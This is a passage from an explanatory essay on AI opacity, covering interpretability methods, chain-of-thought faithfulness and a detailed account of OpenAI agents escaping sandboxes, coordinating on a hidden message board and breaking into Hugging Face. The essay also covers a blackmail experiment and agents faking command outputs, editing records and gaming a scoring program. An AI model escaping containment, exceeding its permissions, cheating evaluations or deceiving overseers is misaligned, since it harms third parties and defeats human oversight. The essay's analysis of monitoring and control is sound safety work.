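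The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Rudin says COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. The three rules matched a secret formula, which doesn't show that they would match a neural network. But she reports that standard machine-learning methods predict re-arrest about equally well, and the readable pneumonia model lost little or no accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues, however, note that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains with images, though she thinks engineers can make even image models partly readable without losing accuracy. The two sides disagree mainly about how many tasks need a black box. Rudin's case is strongest for data like the bank's 20 figures, so the bank should at least try a readable model first.

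She suggests a law that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Either law would make the bank justify its network, but wouldn't do much about chatbots, since nobody has found a short list of rules that can write a letter.

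### Explanations added afterwards

When engineers use a second program to explain the outputs of an opaque one, they call the result a post hoc explanation. Scans coloured to show a doctor which areas mattered most are one kind, known as saliency maps. For tables, a popular method is SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Suppose the bank's network gives the average applicant a 10% chance of default and gives one woman 18%. SHAP might divide the 8 points like this:

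- one missed payment: +7
- two years in her present job: +3
- money left over each month: −2

She learns what counted against her, and the figures add up. But she can't tell from them whether the missed payment would have mattered less if she had been in her job longer.

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself.

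Saliency maps can fail in a more obvious way. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. A doctor can use a map to see which parts of a scan influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them.

Rudin's general argument is weaker than these examples, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. If the bank reruns an application without the missed payment and the network approves it, the bank can truthfully say that the missed payment made the difference. More worryingly, people may not notice when an explanation contains no information. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. In another study, people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones.

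Hatherley and colleagues still defend post hoc explanations in medicine. They point out that doctors rely on each other's explanations, which often have the same fault. Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used a model to help them look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

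Other studies have found that doctors and models together are less accurate with explanations than without, and Hatherley and colleagues say researchers need to learn why the results differ. Until they do, a hospital could test an explanation tool by checking whether its own doctors make fewer mistakes with it. Fewer mistakes would justify using the tool there, but would not show that the maps correctly describe the network's calculation.

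### Looking for concepts inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to read the calculation itself. They begin with a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. In the loan network, the activations of the first hidden layer are 50 numbers for each applicant. A language model has far more, and they are hard to read one at a time because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units. They assume that each activation is roughly a sum of a few such patterns, which they call features:

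activation ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

A typical study goes through these steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations.
2. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few patterns out of a stock of many thousands.
3. They look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a name, such as "legal terms".
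4. For a single prompt, they estimate how much each active feature affected later features and the final output, and draw the links as a diagram called an attribution graph.
5. They strengthen, remove or swap a feature and check whether the output changes as its name would suggest.

The last step matters because the name is only a guess. A feature that is strong in legal texts might be responding to long sentences rather than to legal content.

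Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as partly revealing the steps a model took to reach an output. One finding from this work, which readers discuss under Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, is that when Anthropic's language model Claude writes rhyming verse, it chooses the word that will end a line before writing the line that leads to it. Because Claude produces text one word or part of a word at a time, the finished poem cannot show when Claude chose the rhyme.

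Other groups doubt that sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known patterns. In their more realistic test, a few patterns were common and most were rare. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, and the best found 43%. They found almost only the common ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because the features behind a rare and dangerous behaviour may be rare too.

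Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. For comparison, they kept part of some autoencoders at or near random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders should have done much worse on the usual tests than fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
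| Finding features with a recognisable meaning | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to what the model says | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of having found the model's own concepts. The fully trained features may still be meaningful, since even the partly random autoencoders learned something. The last row is the most troubling, because changing a feature and watching the output was supposed to check all the earlier steps.

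Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's main results on an open model, Llama 3.1. They extracted features and used them to steer the model, but they advise "major caution" about claims to understand and control models in this way. The title suggests one reason, since an overseer who relied on the name "coffee" would not expect that feature to respond to coffins.

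### Words that a model has not said

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a method that doesn't need an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the words the model was likely to produce, either next or later on. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, so that it would reflect the model's general tendencies rather than one context. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation for a new activation is:

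word scores = W × J × activation

Here J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W turns the last layer's activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is working with. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for J. They call the part of the activations that it picks out the J-space.

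In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The lens detected "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6.

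They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated middle step, replacing that step with a random alternative. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of "6", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the middle step before working out the answer.

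The lens can also reveal information relevant to safety. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, which would normally suggest a true rate below about 1.7%. The researchers then removed the patterns for words like "fake" and reran the trials. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of trials, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

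This experiment shows that a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test, and that people can sometimes discover this by examining the model's internals. It doesn't establish how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, because the researchers had altered the model.

Another experiment shows that the lens can miss information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have had information about the language somewhere that the swap didn't reach.

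Gurnee and colleagues think practised bad behaviour might likewise bypass the J-space, so they don't claim that monitoring it would be enough. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item, and it lists them without showing how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method failed on a small language model from 2019. An outside researcher has reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a recent open model. Model size may explain the difference, since Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and don't know whether small ones have a similar J-space.

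### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many recent models write out steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is the easiest evidence to read, and it can show part of the calculation because the model may need what it has written. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

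A model can write out reasoning steps that played no part in finding its answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a maths example in which Claude first decided what number the calculation should produce and then wrote steps that led to it. Someone who checked only whether each step followed from the last might never notice.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

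These percentages cover only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, so they don't mean that 61% to 75% of all written reasoning is false. The models could often use a hint without writing anything down. On a problem too long to solve without notes, the text may reveal more. The results also come from models that are now more than a year old, and newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

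A chain of thought can be good evidence of a problem even when it is poor evidence of safety. If a bank's AI agent writes that it plans to relabel overdue loans, the bank should stop it. If the agent doesn't mention such a plan, the bank learns much less about whether it will relabel them.

### What share of a model's behaviour can people explain?

Nobody has a defensible figure for how much of a large language model can be read today, though several published numbers look like one. The developers of attribution graphs reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so they might have got a very different number from a random sample of what people ask Claude.

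Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations, but it can affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new one among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside parts.

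The small readable part, called the J-space, can therefore have a large effect on what a model says about its thinking, but it has little effect on much else. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space most heavily, the model's scores on a standard multiple-choice exam hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Any percentage given for how much of a model can be read would depend on which tasks researchers counted.

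## Is opacity more dangerous when systems act on their own?

How well people need to understand a model depends partly on how its outputs are used. If the bank's network produces a strange number and a loan officer checks the file, she can ignore the number. If the network sends the refusal letter itself, the bank may not learn of the mistake until the applicant complains, if it learns at all. Opacity makes a system's mistakes harder to foresee, and letting it act on its own removes the last chance to catch them before they do harm.

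Invented figures show how opacity and autonomy combine. Suppose the bank decides 200,000 applications a year. Staff can read the scorecard and correct it in advance, so it makes an unforeseen mistake in only 1 decision in 1,000, compared with 1 in 200 for the network. An officer who reviews each decision catches half of these mistakes.

| Unforeseen mistakes a year | With the officer | Without her | Added by removing her |
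|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Network | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

Removing the officer therefore does five times as much damage when the system is opaque. But if she had stopped paying attention and caught only one mistake in ten, removing her would let through only 100 more of the network's mistakes. Autonomy makes opacity more dangerous mainly when it replaces effective human review.

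### The same mistake with a weapon attached

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera give a military version of this comparison. Security staff use an opaque system to pick out threats, and it flags an unarmed man. Something in its training must have caused the mistake, but the staff couldn't have predicted it. Since the system only gives advice, somebody checks the video footage, sees that the man has no weapon, and leaves him alone. Suppose instead that the same system is part of a weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat. It makes the same mistake for the same unknown reason, and the man may be dead before anyone looks at the footage. If the weapon is out of communication range, nobody can call off the attack even if they notice the mistake.

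The reviewer didn't need to understand the system to catch its mistake, because the footage gave her separate evidence about the man. A loan officer who sees only one number per file has no such evidence, so her review protects applicants much less.

Opacity also makes it harder to set limits in advance. A commander who knew that the system mistook camera tripods for rifles could keep it away from journalists. If she doesn't know what mistakes it might make, she can only use general limits, such as confining it to a small area for a few hours.

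Wood and Rebera conclude that, other things being equal, commanders should not deploy opaque systems. They make an exception for a commander who expects to run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander can handle the threats she faces now but would start to make dangerous mistakes if the enemy opened another front. She has no spare staff, and her more predictable machines can't help enough. She could let an opaque system analyse surveillance data or launch interceptors when preset conditions are met. She could let it handle every step of an attack, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

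Restricting the system to missiles and drones is sensible because they carry no crew, though this still depends on the system not mistaking an airliner for a missile. Wood and Rebera's test for excessive delegation is less convincing. They say a commander who has delegated anything should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise she could have done more herself. But a commander with so little in reserve will struggle to handle a surprise, and surprises are the main danger of an opaque system. She also has to assess her own tiredness while she is tired. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by having superiors take the decision away from people who are unfit to make it.

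Wood and Rebera also want operators to learn the signs that a system is close to its limits, as a handler does with an animal. This could work for a system that stays the same, but less well for one that engineers retrain every few weeks. Wood and Rebera mention such retraining as an obstacle to reviewing these systems.

### Aims that tests might miss

The system that flagged the unarmed man had learned a bad pattern, but it wasn't pursuing anything. A more alarming claim is that a capable model might have aims its makers cannot see, and behave well only while someone is testing it. An "aim" here need not be a conscious wish. It can be a lasting tendency to steer towards some result by whatever means are available. The argument runs roughly like this:

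1. Training adjusts a model according to how its outputs score, whatever produced them inside the model.
2. A model that does what its makers want can therefore get the same scores as one that does so only when someone is checking.
3. If a model can tell a test from real use, tests of its behaviour may not reveal which kind it is.
4. Its makers would then have to look inside it, or wait until it misbehaved in use.

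The bank's calculation about 5,990 tests assumed that the network treats a test like any other application. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden aim. The tests change the odds as follows:

odds after the tests = odds before × (chance that a model with the aim passes ÷ chance that a model without it passes)

If both kinds of model are certain to pass, the fraction is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 no matter how many tests the bank runs.

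But the model would have to recognise almost every test. If it failed to recognise one test in 1,000, and misbehaved every time that happened, it would have only a 0.25% chance of passing all 5,990. If it also waited for a good opportunity to misbehave, and only one in 100 of the unrecognised tests offered one, its chance of passing them all would rise to about 94%. Running large numbers of tests is therefore still useful, but much less so against a model that waits for an opportunity.

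Researchers have found evidence for parts of this argument. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating to score points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in a blackmail scenario after researchers suppressed signs that it recognised the scenario as fictional. Neither result shows that a model carries a hidden aim from one task to the next.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made opacity central to this worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that engineers grow a language model more than they build it, because they set the conditions for its development but don't design its internal mechanisms. Since they don't understand those mechanisms, they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, he argued, any more than asking someone whether he is a terrorist would.

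He also thought that opacity makes the danger hard to prove. Researchers had trained models to deceive people in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no solid evidence that deception or power-seeking had arisen naturally in real use. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. His account of the evidence was fair in 2025, and the lack of solid evidence limits what his argument can establish. Being unable to see a model's aims is a reason to investigate them, but it doesn't make hostile aims any more likely than harmless ones.

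Amodei wanted something like a medical scan that would detect a wide range of faults in a model. In an early trial, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He advised companies not to train models directly on the results of such scans, because the training might teach a model to pass the scans without removing its faults.

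His timetable was less reassuring. He would bet on reliable scans within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the scans would come three to nine years late. He suggested that restricting exports of advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could spend part of it on interpretability, but this would not close the gap. Anthropic itself aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, sooner than he would bet on. Amodei also acknowledged that his company hoped to profit from interpretability, so he had a commercial interest in the subject when he advised rivals to invest in it, though he could have kept quiet about it if profit were his only motive.

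### Is the window closing?

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, take a similar view in a June 2026 editorial in *Science*. They say people have less and less time to understand AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they think partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk before the risk becomes too deeply embedded to undo, and that people don't have to understand every parameter.

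Horvitz and West describe several trends that could reduce even this partial understanding. AI systems already help to design and refine other AI systems, and people may see the results improve while learning less about how. AI agents already exchange messages, which could drift away from language that people can follow. Agents that work with the same person for months could build a detailed picture of her fears and her need to belong, while she learns little about them. Models are also becoming better at recognising tests, so they could give evaluators the expected answers. Finally, people may slowly lose interest in understanding and guiding AI, a worry similar to gradual disempowerment.

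Each trend has already begun, but the loss of understanding is mostly a forecast. Horvitz and West don't claim to have measured how fast the opportunity to understand these systems is shrinking. Some of the trends could also help people, since an AI system that designs another could record what it changed and why. Horvitz and West recommend such records, along with communication between agents that people can read and tests that more closely resemble real use.

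### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, though no person had told them to. The incident is a good test of these arguments because the agents acted for days without approval, exchanged thousands of messages, and left records that investigators could read.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can break into software, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to be able to reach the internet or agents working on other tasks. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents found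 flaws in it that let them leave each other messages and reach the internet.

- **12 May:** during training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **4–5 July:** heavy use by agents crashes the shared service. The security staff begin repairs, which also wipe the message board, but they don't realise how significant it was.
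- **8 July:** agents set up a new board.
- **11–12 July:** agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **19 July:** an alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents inside the company's own research network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects these agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, the company didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI took another four days to find out that its own agents were responsible.

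At OpenAI's invitation, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

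Judging by their written reasoning, the agents had petty motives. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, but some had read a research paper about the evaluation and concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says its own version of the scoring program did not make this check. The agents therefore had no need to break into another company, and the attack did not improve their scores.

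Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked.

### What went wrong?

OpenAI failed to foresee what its model would do. When its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model, they found that agents had increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The researchers suspect that this made the later break-in more likely, and that agents began leaving messages for each other because OpenAI had trained models to cooperate on other tasks. Both explanations are tentative. Opacity did contribute, because with a better understanding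 of how training shapes a model, OpenAI might have seen the danger months earlier.

But the agents' aim was hardly hidden, since they repeatedly wrote down that they were trying to pass a test. They also misbehaved during testing, rather than behaving well in tests and badly in use. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used with ChatGPT. The missing safeguards seem to have mattered more than any secret plan, though OpenAI took this measurement itself, after the event.

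The containment also failed. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. The bank can rely on its lending cap because the network cannot alter it, but the sandbox held agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into software. Once a system can attack the limits around it, those limits work only if somebody knows what the system can do, or at least watches what it tries.

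The most avoidable failure was that nobody acted on records that people could read. One team saw the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled the July crash did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, some of the messages would have alarmed anyone who read them. One agent described its work as an "arguably unauthorized" attack on a third party but continued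 with it.

Requiring a person to approve each step would probably have stopped the attack, just as human approval protected the unarmed man in Wood and Rebera's example. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals are mildly encouraging, but a safety plan couldn't rely on them, because the agents that refused couldn't stop hundreds of others from continuing.

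### Reading the records afterwards

OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. The investigators could use these to work out who had proposed what, why agents joined, and which of their plans failed. They had far more evidence than someone trying to interpret the weights of the loan network. Horvitz and West's fear that agents might communicate in ways people cannot follow had not yet come true, although the messages were terse and full of private jargon.

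The transcripts were imperfect evidence, though. More than 7% contained false outputs, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The examples investigators found were simple tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no sign that the agents had altered the originals. Most of this was meant to fool the automatic scoring, and Greenblatt says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That conclusion is less secure than the finding that they planned to cheat, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced it.

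The volume of text was a problem too. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. Commenters discussing the *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the main model used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity. In one case, a model reading the transcripts failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that this was deliberate, but an overseer who depends on such summaries could miss an attack even when every message is in plain English. One commenter worried that coordinated attacks might eventually look harmless in each individual transcript.

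Several readers also questioned whether the investigation was independent. OpenAI limited it to one week of activity and to particular questions, could remove material from the report, and did not let the investigators query the model mainly responsible. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report, and Greenblatt says that OpenAI did not pay for the work. The investigators had agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards, so they did not check its claims about them. OpenAI is therefore the only source for how well monitoring would have worked, although the account of what the agents wrote has some outside support.

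In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but says that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Hugging Face is a partial exception because it detected the attack on its own systems, though it couldn't find out where the attack came from until OpenAI told it. This kind of opacity comes from secrecy, so a law could reduce it without any advance in interpretability.

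### Is AI a technology like any other?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI much as they have with other powerful technologies. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes would have serious consequences, which would leave time for familiar measures such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and backup systems. In their view, people can keep control without a breakthrough that guarantees every model has good aims.

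Much of what happened in July supports them. OpenAI left an experiment unmonitored, set tasks that might be impossible, and did not pass on a warning. Investigators of industrial accidents would recognise all these mistakes. Many of the remedies are also ordinary. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and evaluations in which they can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

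The incident is harder to fit with the expectation that slow adoption will give people time. No one had yet adopted the model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it. A hospital that waits ten years before letting AI choose treatments can still be attacked by agents that escape from someone else's laboratory. Institutions would have to control how companies develop and test models as well as how customers use them. OpenAI was better placed than almost any institution to control its agents, yet they attacked its own network for six days before it found them there.

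Other critics think that talk of runaway machines lets companies off too lightly. In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, compares it to Frankenstein, because people who watch the monster forget about the doctor. He argues that an AI system can act only through infrastructure, permissions and goals that people have provided, and that an engineer who switches on a model that can carry out cyberattacks and does nothing to limit the damage is responsible. He also finds it odd that the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are the ones who profit most from building it.

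Garzón is right that OpenAI's choices explain much of what happened. People at the company decided to test a model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards and no monitoring. But he goes too far when he says that people program all of an AI system's goals in advance. Nobody at OpenAI programmed agents to form a group or break into another company, although training may have made both more likely.

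Garzón also concludes that humanity isn't about to lose control of AI, because a small, wealthy minority has always held it. This conflates responsibility with control. OpenAI was responsible for its agents throughout July, but for much of that month it could neither foresee nor detect their actions. It still had the power to stop them, but used it only after an alert on 19 July. Taking power away from the owners of AI companies, as Garzón proposes, might lead to more cautious choices about which experiments to run, but whoever ran them would still need a secure sandbox and someone to read the messages.
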